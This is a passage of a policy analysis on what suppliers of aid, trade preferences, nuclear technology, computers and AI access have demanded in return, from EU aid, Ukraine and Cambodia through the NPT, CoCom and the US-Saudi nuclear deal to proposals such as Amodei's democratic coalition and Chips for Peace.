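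*Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* (Iannantuoni 2021), a preliminary draft, reanalyzes the same data, which cover EU aid budgeted from 1986 to 2005. A recipient got roughly 15% more EU aid after its former colonizer held the presidency during the autumn budget talks. A spring presidency, which has no control over the budget, made no difference, as expected if budget control explains the increase. Together, the draft's two estimates imply that the typical increase in aid raised a country's score by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-14 human rights index.

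She found no significant effect on democracy, or on a second human rights measure that corrects for monitors becoming stricter over time. When she examined the presidencies one by one, only France's two clearly favored its former colonies, and that pattern disappeared once she controlled for other differences between countries. The experiment therefore shows that a small reward can produce a small, temporary improvement in some places, but it is much weaker evidence that aid leads to democracy.

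### The EU's eastern neighbors

The EU offered Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine closer trade and political ties through its neighborhood policy, but for most of the policy's history it did not offer them membership. Buscaneanu and Li (2024), in *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, compared the five countries case by case and then statistically, using data for each country over time. They separated the burden of adopting EU regulations from "transformation costs", the burden of changing how a country is governed. Higher transformation costs were associated with lower levels of democracy, and countries where the benefits of change outweighed the burden tended to consolidate democracy.

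TU Dresden's *"Ends" that Do Not End* (2023), a summary of the study, attributes much of the burden to informal institutions, the unwritten rules by which people actually gain office, contracts and protection. A parliament can quickly pass an anti-corruption law while ministers keep giving contracts to their friends. ECFR's *A problem shared* similarly criticizes the EU's partnership with these countries for letting local elites build a "facade democracy".

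An earlier paper by Buscaneanu, *Domestic facilitators and impediments to EU democracy promotion in its Eastern neighbourhood*, found that the differences between the five political systems matched the balance of what rulers stood to gain and lose from reform, but not differences in economic development. However, the sample is only five countries, and the explanation is nearly circular. An autocrat has more to lose from democratic change than an elected government does, so high potential losses and low democracy will occur together even if the EU's offer has no effect.

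### When someone else will pay

An alternative supplier reduces B. It can also raise r, because the first supplier may fear losing the target to its rival and keep providing benefits whatever the target does. And it can raise s by making refusal safer, since a rival's loan can keep a ruler in office afterward.

Africa during the Cold War is the standard example. A Western donor that cut off a dictator might push the regime toward Moscow, so threats to cut aid were hard to believe. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalyzed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that the small positive effect of aid on democracy over the whole period was confined to the years when the Cold War was ending or over. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, reaches a compatible result. Aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold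 War, although strategically important autocracies could still use it to resist change afterward.

The timing fits the argument about rival suppliers, but the Soviet collapse also discredited one-party rule and cut off money and weapons to Soviet clients. African governments might have held more elections in the 1990s even if Western donors had asked for nothing.

China's rise as a large donor provides a second test. Xiaojun Li found that aid from the rich democracies did less to promote democracy in sub-Saharan Africa after China became a major donor in the early 2000s, as Shinn (2017) reports in *Aid Conditionality in Africa*. The effect therefore appeared when one rival left and shrank when another arrived, and the two changes together are more persuasive than either alone. They aren't conclusive, because after 2001 Western governments also began to value African rulers as partners against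 terrorism, which would have raised r even without China.

Rulers can also turn to some development banks and funds run mainly by other autocracies. Cottiero and Schneider studied lending to 143 countries from 1967 to 2021 by 18 regional institutions whose members were mostly autocracies for at least part of their history. These institutions lent more to authoritarian governments that faced acute threats, such as armed conflict at home. There was little evidence that they did the same for democracies, and lending by democratic institutions had no consistent relationship with conflict in autocracies. Western lenders often ask for subsidy cuts and open accounts, which are especially risky for a ruler in trouble. The autocratic lenders therefore help most when Western pressure might otherwise have worked.

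### Ukraine in 2013

In 2013 the EU was ready to sign an association agreement with Ukraine that included a far-reaching trade deal. It first wanted progress on elections, judicial reform and "selective justice", which chiefly meant the imprisonment of Yulia Tymoshenko, a former prime minister. Tymoshenko had come within four percentage points of beating President Viktor Yanukovych in 2010, and the next presidential election was due in 2015, so s was high for Yanukovych even though freeing one prisoner might seem a narrow demand.

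Ukraine was also running out of foreign currency. The EU would lend it about €610 million only if it agreed to a program with the International Monetary Fund, which wanted higher gas prices for households. Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border that August to show how signing would damage Ukraine's trade.

On November 21 the Ukrainian parliament rejected bills that would have let Tymoshenko go abroad for medical treatment, and the government suspended preparations to sign. On December 17 President Vladimir Putin agreed to lend Ukraine $15 billion and cut its gas price by about a third. The Russian offer was larger and faster, and it did not require Yanukovych to release his rival. With that alternative available, the EU's offer had little or no value to him, even if he fully believed it.

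Yanukovych had misjudged the risk of refusing. Protesters gathered in Kyiv on the night of the announcement, and far more people joined them after riot police beat students on November 30. When Ukrainian pollsters surveyed the crowd a week later, 70% said the beatings had brought them there and 54% named the refusal to sign. In January parliament passed harsh laws against protest. About 100 protesters had died by the time Yanukovych fled on the night of February 21, 2014.

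The new government signed the agreement in two parts, in March and June. Freedom House improved Ukraine's political rights score for 2014 from 4 to 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). In 2019 the sitting president lost an election heavily and left office. But Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the east, and people in those areas lost most of their political rights.

Conditional access failed to persuade Yanukovych, but it gave his opponents a cause, as the membership offer had in Slovakia. Police violence did at least as much to bring protesters to the square. Russia's money was also conditional. Russia had paid only $3 billion when Yanukovych fell, and it withdrew the gas discount that spring.

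### Cambodia in 2020

Cambodia had exported to the EU duty-free since 2001 under Everything But Arms, a scheme for the world's poorest countries. The country's main opposition party won about 44% of the vote in the 2013 national election and again in local elections in June 2017. That September the police arrested the party's leader, Kem Sokha, for treason, and in November the Supreme Court dissolved the party. In 2018 the party of Prime Minister Hun Sen, who had governed since 1985, won every seat in parliament.

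In February 2019 the EU began a formal procedure to withdraw Cambodia's trade preferences. Hun Sen made some concessions, and in November 2019 a court released Kem Sokha from house arrest days before the Commission was due to send Cambodia its findings. Kem Sokha still could not leave the country or take part in politics, and the opposition party stayed banned.

In August 2020 the EU restored ordinary tariffs on about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia, roughly €1 billion a year of clothing, shoes, travel goods and sugar. It spared the rest partly to protect garment workers, most of them women. The ordinary tariff on most clothing is 12%, so the extra duty on €1 billion of goods would be about €120 million a year, shared between factories and European importers. To avoid that loss, Cambodia's government would have had to risk a fair election against a party that had already won 44% of the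 vote.

When a country offers benefits in exchange for reform, its allies can weaken the offer as much as its rivals do. China promised Cambodia about $590 million in aid in January 2019 and signed a free trade agreement with it two months after the EU tariffs took effect. Hun Sen could present this as proof that he did not need Europe, but China makes its own clothes and buys few from Cambodia. The United States was the larger replacement market, and its imports from Cambodia rose in 2020 while the EU's fell. Washington had criticized the same repression but kept its market open to Cambodian clothes.

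Political rights did not recover. In March 2023 a court sentenced Kem Sokha to 27 years of house arrest. The authorities kept the strongest remaining opposition party off the ballot for the July election, and Hun Sen's party won 120 of the 125 seats. He then passed the premiership to his son.

Chinese support made it easier for Hun Sen to refuse, but he probably would have refused without it. Losing €120 million a year, little of it his own money, was a small price for staying in power. Ukraine was different because Yanukovych could choose between two large rewards, and because the country still had an opposition, independent television and contested elections through which people could punish him for his choice.

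### Rulers who accept the risk

Some rulers do accept regime-level demands. In November 1991 donors meeting in Paris suspended new aid to Kenya, and within about a week President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalize opposition parties. The demand looked likely to end his rule, but Moi controlled state broadcasting and the electoral machinery and could hope his opponents would split. They did, and he won the 1992 election with 36% of the vote. He won again in 1997, and his party lost power only in 2002, when the constitution barred him from running. Since Moi had good reason to think he would win, s was much lower than an outsider might have guessed.

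A ruler can also misjudge s in this direction. Kenneth Kaunda, who had governed Zambia for 27 years, allowed a multiparty election in 1991, lost it with about a quarter of the vote, and left office. Donors who ask for elections may succeed partly because rulers are overconfident.

Decline can lead rulers to accept reform, as confidence can, because it makes refusal dangerous. By late 1989 the government of Benin could not pay its civil servants, strikes had spread, and France was unwilling to keep rescuing it without political change. President Mathieu Kérékou accepted a national conference that took away most of his powers. He lost the 1991 election but had immunity from prosecution, and in 1996 he ran again and won. If he had refused in 1990, he might well have fallen anyway, without the immunity, so s was close to zero or negative. V had also shrunk, because the treasury he controlled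 was nearly empty.

In such cases a modest offer can be enough, which helps explain why conditions on aid seemed to work so well in Africa in the early 1990s. But a supplier can do little to bring these circumstances about. It cannot make a ruler popular, and if it tries to hasten the decline by cutting off trade or credit, a rival may offer a loan.

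## What nuclear technology and computer exports were exchanged for

Governments that exported reactors and computers usually asked for limits on their use and seldom for political reform. These exports give the supplier less control than tariff cuts or loans do, because the buyer learns from the technology, may be able to copy it and may use it for weapons. A government can reverse a tariff cut or stop paying out a loan, and the credits that Soviet leaders wanted from Washington in the 1970s would have given the United States this kind of control.

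### How technology differs from lower tariffs

In the late 1960s Soviet engineers began copying IBM's System/360 computers, and factories across the Soviet bloc built machines of this type for about two decades. The copies came out years after the originals and were less reliable, so copying did not close the gap with the West. But once the engineers understood the design, they would keep that knowledge even under an American embargo.

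Civilian machines can have military uses. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter, so analysts disagree about how much the machines helped.

A new government inherits the technology that its predecessors received. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, when the Shah was an ally. It stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution, but the new rulers kept the reactor and later bought fuel from Argentina.

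Suppose a technology is worth 100 to a government, and 70 of that is know-how the country would keep after a cutoff. Once the supplier has delivered the technology, it can threaten to take away only the other 30. If reversing a political reform is worth 50 to the ruler, that threat is too small to prevent it. The threat of losing a tariff preference worth 100 a year might be large enough.

The supplier also has to consider what it would lose if the buyer diverted the technology to weapons. If the supplier gains 10 from a sale and would lose 1,000 from diversion, the sale makes sense only when the chance of diversion is below 1%. So a supplier has a strong reason to ask first for terms that lower this chance.

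### The price of nuclear help

The nuclear offer began with President Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the United Nations General Assembly. The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested nuclear weapons, so the United States could no longer keep the science to itself. Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from governments and use it for power, medicine and farming. He also hoped these contributions would shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency began work the following year.

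The IAEA's statute requires a country that receives the agency's help to promise not to use it for any military purpose and to accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. Under Article III, the agency may not attach "political, economic, military, or other conditions incompatible with" the statute. This wording permits some conditions, such as the promise about military use, but nothing in the statute makes help conditional on elections or civil rights.

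Communist governments could therefore join. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and East Germany printed the statute in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), soon after it joined.

The United States also signed agreements with individual countries under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act. Its partners in the 1950s included Franco's Spain, Salazar's Portugal, the Shah's Iran and apartheid South Africa. These agreements limited what the partners could do with American material but did not require them to change how they governed.

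The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this practice into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognized their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and committed members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The five states that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Some proposals for sharing AI now cite this bargain as a precedent.

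Members can withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance spreads nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving it were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller countered that countries with nuclear power programs have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, partly because such programs attract foreign scrutiny. The two findings are compatible because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance, while Miller examined only power programs. Those programs usually involve more inspection and more dependence on foreign suppliers.

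### India's test of 1974

Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS in the 1950s, and the United States sold it the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no promise.

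Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the knowledge it had already shared. Indian engineers finished a Canadian-designed power reactor by themselves and then built more than a dozen others based on it. They ran the CIRUS reactor until 2010.

Fuel was easier to cut off, at least in principle. In 1978 Congress made inspections at all of a country's nuclear sites a condition of receiving American reactors or fuel. India refused, so the United States stopped fueling two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. France took over the supply in 1982, with American consent.

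India was an elected democracy when it tested the device, so a demand for free elections would not have prevented the diversion. Inspections would have made the diversion much harder to hide. The main suppliers responded to the test by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the rules on exports and safeguards.

### The United States and Saudi Arabia

The United States has sought a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia since 2012. For most of that time, the United States wanted the kingdom to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, and to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). Neither demand concerned how the kingdom is governed. After Saudi agents murdered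 the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, some members of Congress cited the killing, mainly as a reason not to trust the government with nuclear technology.

The United Arab Emirates accepted a 2009 agreement that lets Washington end nuclear cooperation if the country enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel. Saudi Arabia refused such terms, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said it would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

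Saudi Arabia had other potential suppliers. By July 2024 it had reportedly approved bidders from China, France, South Korea and Russia to build two large reactors. These alternatives may have been weaker than they looked, because Saudi Arabia had extended the bidding several times and foreign companies might need American consent to export designs containing American technology.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 without either of the old commitments. It calls for a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense, and it could permit enrichment up to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A separate safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol but seems to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. In return, American companies get a central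 role for 30 years and foreign competitors are largely shut out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The negotiators tried to limit what Saudi engineers could learn. One option is for the United States to build and run the enrichment plant itself. Davenport (2026) says in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that it is unclear how Washington would stop information from leaking or protect the plant in a war. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement. If the study finds against enrichment, Riyadh will reportedly be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another partner.

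Soon after Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement, President Trump announced a further condition, that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords and so recognize Israel. This condition concerns foreign relations and is not in the agreement's text. Officials still insist on it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. Adding a condition after the signing gives Riyadh less reason to believe it will be rewarded for meeting the others.

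On December 1, two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on a measure to block the Saudi nuclear agreement, but the measure was unlikely to pass, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026). AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

The concession may spread beyond Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates' agreement promises it terms no less favorable than those given to other countries in the Middle East, so it can now ask to renegotiate.

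### CoCom and the computers

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal group that from about 1950 restricted what its members sold to communist states. By 1991 it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses.

In the 1980s the club let China buy faster computers than the Soviet bloc could, because Washington saw China as a counterweight to Moscow. After the Tiananmen killings, the United States halted further easing for China but left the existing limits in place. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (1990) describes a White House proposal from that May that still used the "China Green Line" as its measure. The White House wanted to lift controls on computers up to half that speed for all buyers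 and to license faster ones, up to the line, for civilian users. Hungary, which had just held free elections, was only then catching up with China in its access to computers.

CoCom cut its industrial list by a third in June 1990 and agreed in May 1991 to halve what remained, partly because the controls no longer worked. The spread of some technologies was making the existing lists obsolete, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991). Ordinary personal computers were on sale all over the world, so permission to buy them was no longer much of a reward.

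CoCom offered Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia better terms than the rest of the bloc. It would lift its restrictions on them once they had set up their own export controls to keep Western equipment from reaching the Soviet Union. In the meantime, they could apply to buy computers with twice the speed of the general limit, according to Tech Monitor, a trade publication. For advanced telephone equipment, Washington also wanted a list of authorized uses and inspections to verify them. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) suggested making some of these inspections unannounced and stating the possibility of inspection as a condition of sale.

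Hungary issued its main decree on export controls in October 1990. Companies had to register before trading in controlled goods and get a permit for each sensitive export. A committee of ministers, including those for defense and intelligence, approved the permits, and the police could enforce the rules. CoCom took Hungary off its list on May 1, 1992, the first country it had ever removed.

### Whether easing came before reform

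Reform came before President Bush ordered the review of CoCom's controls in January 1990. Poland had held partly free elections in June 1989, Hungary's communists had agreed that autumn to give up one-party rule, and Czechoslovakia's communists had fallen from power in November and December. The dates also show that democracy was not enough to get a country off CoCom's list.

| Country | First fully free parliamentary election | Position under CoCom |
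|---|---|---|
| Hungary | March–April 1990 | Removed in May 1992 |
| Czechoslovakia | June 1990 | Successor states removed shortly before CoCom closed in March 1994 |
| Poland | October 1991 | Still listed in December 1992 |

In December 1992 the list still included Poland, Estonia and Lithuania alongside North Korea, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1992). Hungary had left the list because it had export controls in place.

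Political reform did affect who received the offer. *CoCom and the Future of Conventional Arms Exports* (Hove and von Tersch, 1993), a master's thesis by two American army officers, reports that Hungary's last communist government was already negotiating with CoCom in late 1989, but that the West preferred to wait for the elections. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Relaxation of Restrictions on Exports* (1992) later credited Hungary's removal from CoCom's list to both its democratic transition and its safeguards. Hansard records that when CoCom set up a forum on export controls in June 1992, it invited only listed countries that had "embarked on political reform".

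The prospect of Western technology may have given Hungary's communists another reason to go through with the elections, but it cannot have been a large one, since they had agreed to give up their monopoly on power before CoCom made any offer. Some people argue that decades of CoCom restrictions weakened the Soviet economy and so pushed Mikhail Gorbachev to reform. If they are right, the pressure came from the restrictions themselves, because CoCom had not promised to lift them in exchange for elections.

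Hove and von Tersch doubt that the offer explains even the export controls. Five countries had received much the same offer by 1992, but by late 1993 only Hungary had met the terms. Hungary's arms industry was small and collapsing, with employment falling from about 30,000 to 900, so the country had little to lose by restricting exports. Poland and Czechoslovakia had larger arms industries to protect. In the inequality (q − r) × B > C, the reward B was similar for all five countries, but the cost C differed.

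That conclusion was premature in one respect, because the Czech Republic and Slovakia then passed laws on re-export and also left the list. The offer seems to have worked more slowly where its conditions were harder to meet. By the time these two countries left the list, removal was worth little, and a business executive in Prague told Tech Monitor that the main gain would be less paperwork.

Formal export rules did not guarantee restraint, either. Hungary's government approved sales of small arms to Croatia while Croatia was still part of Yugoslavia, and strengthened its controls in 1991 after the sales became a scandal.

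### Why suppliers asked for security

A security condition protects the supplier directly. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds, while the supplier would learn little about where the uranium went from a freer press in the buyer's country. A president can also admit inspectors with almost no added risk of losing office, so the compliance cost C is far lower than for a free election, unless the government wants to keep the option of building a bomb.

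Political change sometimes makes a country safer to supply. Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear rivalry and accepted mutual inspections after civilians replaced their military rulers in the 1980s. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending, though its leaders may also have wanted to keep them from the next government. No supplier obtained these political changes in exchange for reactors, and a supplier that waits for democracy has no protection until it comes.

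In the 1950s the United States was the main source of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. It could have asked Spain or Iran for political concessions in exchange, but it wanted allies against Moscow and did not make reform a condition. It is therefore unknown whether either country would have agreed.

Later suppliers considered politics when choosing partners. Fuhrmann found that democratic suppliers gave more nuclear help to other democracies, as well as to allies and to the enemies of their enemies. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual rules, after an American campaign that stressed India's democracy. Being a democracy helped India qualify, but in exchange it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection.

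The NPT could not realistically have required political reform. It needed the support of the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, and the signatures of dictatorships that might otherwise build bombs. Requiring free elections would have excluded many of the governments whose nuclear programs most needed inspecting.

The Saudi talks are harder to classify. Earlier administrations insisted on a ban on enrichment and on the Additional Protocol, an inspection agreement in force in about 140 countries, and got no agreement. The Trump administration chose to sign without either. Washington might have obtained more by waiting, since no rival had sold Riyadh a power reactor in the meantime. Elections were much less likely, because the royal family would not accept even the inspections.

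## What is asked in return for access to AI

Nuclear suppliers provided reactors in exchange for promises not to build bombs, and mostly set no conditions on the buyer's politics. Several writers now propose a similar exchange for artificial intelligence, and some of them would add political conditions. These proposals are forms of AI benefit sharing, which means giving other countries the products of AI, the use of AI models, or the chips and know-how to build their own. In one form, hosted access, foreigners use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can cut them off.

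### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr 2025) quotes the essay's central passage. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI by securing its supply chain, building more powerful systems quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits as the carrot.

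Amodei would ask different things of different countries. Most would receive the benefits of AI "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off accepting a bargain too, in which they "give up competing with democracies". Amodei compares the plan to Atoms for Peace.

Neither request clearly requires domestic reform. A monarchy could vote with the coalition at the United Nations and pay for election monitors abroad without holding an election itself. An adversary could stop competing with the democracies and still jail its critics. Amodei may have meant more, since a strategy to promote democracy would presumably extend to the coalition's own supporters eventually, but the passage doesn't make their reform a condition.

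His reason for attaching terms of some kind was that American policymakers had expected free trade to liberalize China, and "that very much didn't happen", he wrote. He also saw no strong reason to think that AI would inherently favor democracy.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more detailed plan that does include a domestic condition. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by harmonizing approval of new drugs. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

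One of the standards is the "rejection of AI-powered repression". Members would need safeguards similar to those Amodei wants for the United States. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and have courts, legislatures and senior human commanders oversee all such weapons. He would stop the government from buying people's data in bulk for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing adverse government action a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own. Amodei proposes these as new American policies, so the United States, the coalition's most important member, would not yet fully meet the standard.

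The list doesn't include elections, but several of the safeguards depend on courts that can rule against the government. A ruler who controls the judges could adopt these safeguards on paper and give up almost nothing. If the coalition insisted that they work in practice, it would be asking for liberalization, and requiring independent courts would be a regime-level demand. How much an autocrat would have to concede therefore depends on how strictly the coalition would judge compliance, which Amodei doesn't specify.

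He does say that each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This is hard to reconcile with a condition about how governments watch and police their own people, unless he means only that the coalition could refuse a country entry but not make laws for it.

### How far it resembles EU accession

The 2026 plan looks a lot like EU enlargement. Existing members set the standards, outsiders must meet them to join, and the main reward is membership itself. Amodei wants joining the coalition to become more attractive, and staying out less attractive, as the coalition grows. EU enlargement put pressure on countries that fell behind in the same way.

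But the EU had the Commission to measure candidates against published criteria, and Amodei names no body to judge applicants and no timetable. He also doesn't explain what would happen to a member that turned repressive after joining, a problem the EU had with Hungary and Poland. New EU members got a vote on the Union's rules, whereas Amodei leaves open whether countries joining his coalition late would have any say over its standards.

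The two also treat outsiders differently. Where the EU mostly just withheld its rewards, Amodei's coalition would cut its adversaries off from chips and try to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained committed to repression. By Baldwin's test, a government that had been buying those chips would experience this as a punishment, however generous the offer that came with it. (Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this part of the plan.)

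### Corr's plan for China

Corr, a political scientist who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, proposed applying the 2024 idea to China in two stages. In the first, the democracies would offer China civilian goods and services improved by AI if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In the second, they would use AI to defeat Chinese censorship so that Chinese citizens could learn more about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win it.

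Corr also suggests a shortcut. If AI proves as valuable as some people expect, the coalition could trade access to it directly for democratic reforms, or Beijing might voluntarily lift its censorship to get the benefits. He admits that the plan may sound unlikely and says it depends on the democracies securing a monopoly over the most powerful AI. He wanted the G7 and NATO to have at least a joint task force working on it within months.

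The first stage asks for restraint toward other countries, and outsiders could check much of it by watching Chinese ships and aircraft. In the second stage, the coalition would break the censorship without Beijing's consent, so that stage is not an exchange. This complicates the first stage, because a Chinese official who read Corr's article would learn that the coalition providing technology in return for leaving Taiwan alone also planned to use AI against the Communist Party's control of information. The official would have to count the loss of that control as part of what China was giving up. Soviet leaders found out in 1974 that Senator Jackson kept adding demands, whereas Chinese leaders can read the longer list in Corr's article in advance.

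### Safety commitments in place of political ones

Other proposals ask for nothing that would change how a country is governed, apart from how it regulates AI. The most developed of them appeared three months before Amodei's first essay. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, describes a group of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, that would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI at home, so that systems meet common standards against catastrophic risks
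- to share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
- to keep nonmembers from developing or acquiring high-risk systems, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

The sharing is meant to compensate countries for accepting the other two commitments. It could include subsidized use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for a country, training, or cash. O'Keefe thinks the recipient countries should take the lead in deciding what they want, partly because China may offer them technology on easier terms.

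O'Keefe also foresees the problem that Canada had with India's CIRUS reactor. A country might accept chips and a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone with a copy can run), then leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that are safe to give even if the recipient later defects. Subsidized hosted access meets this standard much better than a shipment of chips.

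Experts from a central organization would inspect members, and members would assess each other. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at a tolerable cost. He also expects governments to be less strict with their own AI projects than with private companies.

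O'Keefe says that most states willing to keep the three commitments should be able to join, but he leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. Without that limit, an autocracy could qualify by regulating its AI companies and controlling its exports. CoCom released Hungary from its export restrictions on similar terms, but Hungary had already held elections.

Proposals for what some writers call strategic benefit sharing are looser than this and do not need a new organization. The United States might give an ally monitored use of its best models in return for laws against the spread of dangerous ones. It might give a rival narrow systems that are useful mainly for defense, such as protection against biological weapons, if the rival stopped its riskiest AI development and did not steal American models. The supplier could limit what it gave away by offering older models,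 slowing them down or monitoring their use. A rival that gave up a major AI program would probably want more, perhaps including a say in how the supplier used its own most powerful systems, which would mean sharing power as well as benefits.

### The critics

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks a coalition like Amodei's would be disastrous even if its members were sincere. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West races to build more powerful AI, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence, which can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because both sides would lose if either one finished.

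He proposes that each country set binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards but could not deploy general intelligence until they showed they could control it. The United States and China would later harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow. Neither would have to give the other anything in exchange for political concessions.

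Tegmark's criticism applies more strongly to Amodei's 2024 essay, which called for "scaling quickly", than to his 2026 one. By 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones, with the coalition coordinating these rules. But he still wanted to deny chips to China, which gives Beijing a reason to hurry. The two men differ mainly over which danger is greater. Someone who thinks permanent AI-assisted dictatorship is more likely than loss of control has reason to accept a race that Tegmark would refuse.

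Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, supports Amodei's call for binding regulation but objects to the closed coalition of states. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, which a coalition struggles to provide. Inspectors need access to the countries where the dangers are, including unfriendly ones. Countries that have to obey the rules should help write them, but developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits.

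Ryan prefers the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which included rivals as well as friends, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying advanced AI. Ryan concedes this could be very hard, since talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

The nuclear example supports Ryan on safety, but the NPT gained broad membership by leaving out domestic politics. A body that included China on Ryan's terms would also have to drop any condition about repression. Amodei could keep the condition, but his inspectors would then have no access to China, the country whose AI worries him most.

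Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, rejects even an exchange limited to safety. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published the day before the two presidents were due to meet in Beijing, Singer (2026) discusses a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. He says Washington should turn the deal down, as it did in 2024, and calls a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

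Singer points to the first official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer thinks a narrower conversation has since become possible because Chinese laboratories have begun testing their own models for extreme risks. He suggests the two sides compare testing methods without revealing sensitive details.

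If Singer is right that China now wants to prevent catastrophes for its own reasons, there is little reason to reward it for cooperating. China might still need a reward for steps it would not take alone, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centers.

### Pax Silica

No government has adopted any of these plans. The closest existing initiative is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI needs. China has sponsored a separate organization. The figures below come from the American technology think tank ITIF (2026), Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

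| Agreement | Opened or signed | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains, investment screening, protection of technology |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Rules that favor innovation, joint research and investment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese-sponsored) | July 2026 | 29 | International cooperation on AI and its governance |
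| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | November 2026 | 10 | Five working groups on AI adoption, supply chains and security |

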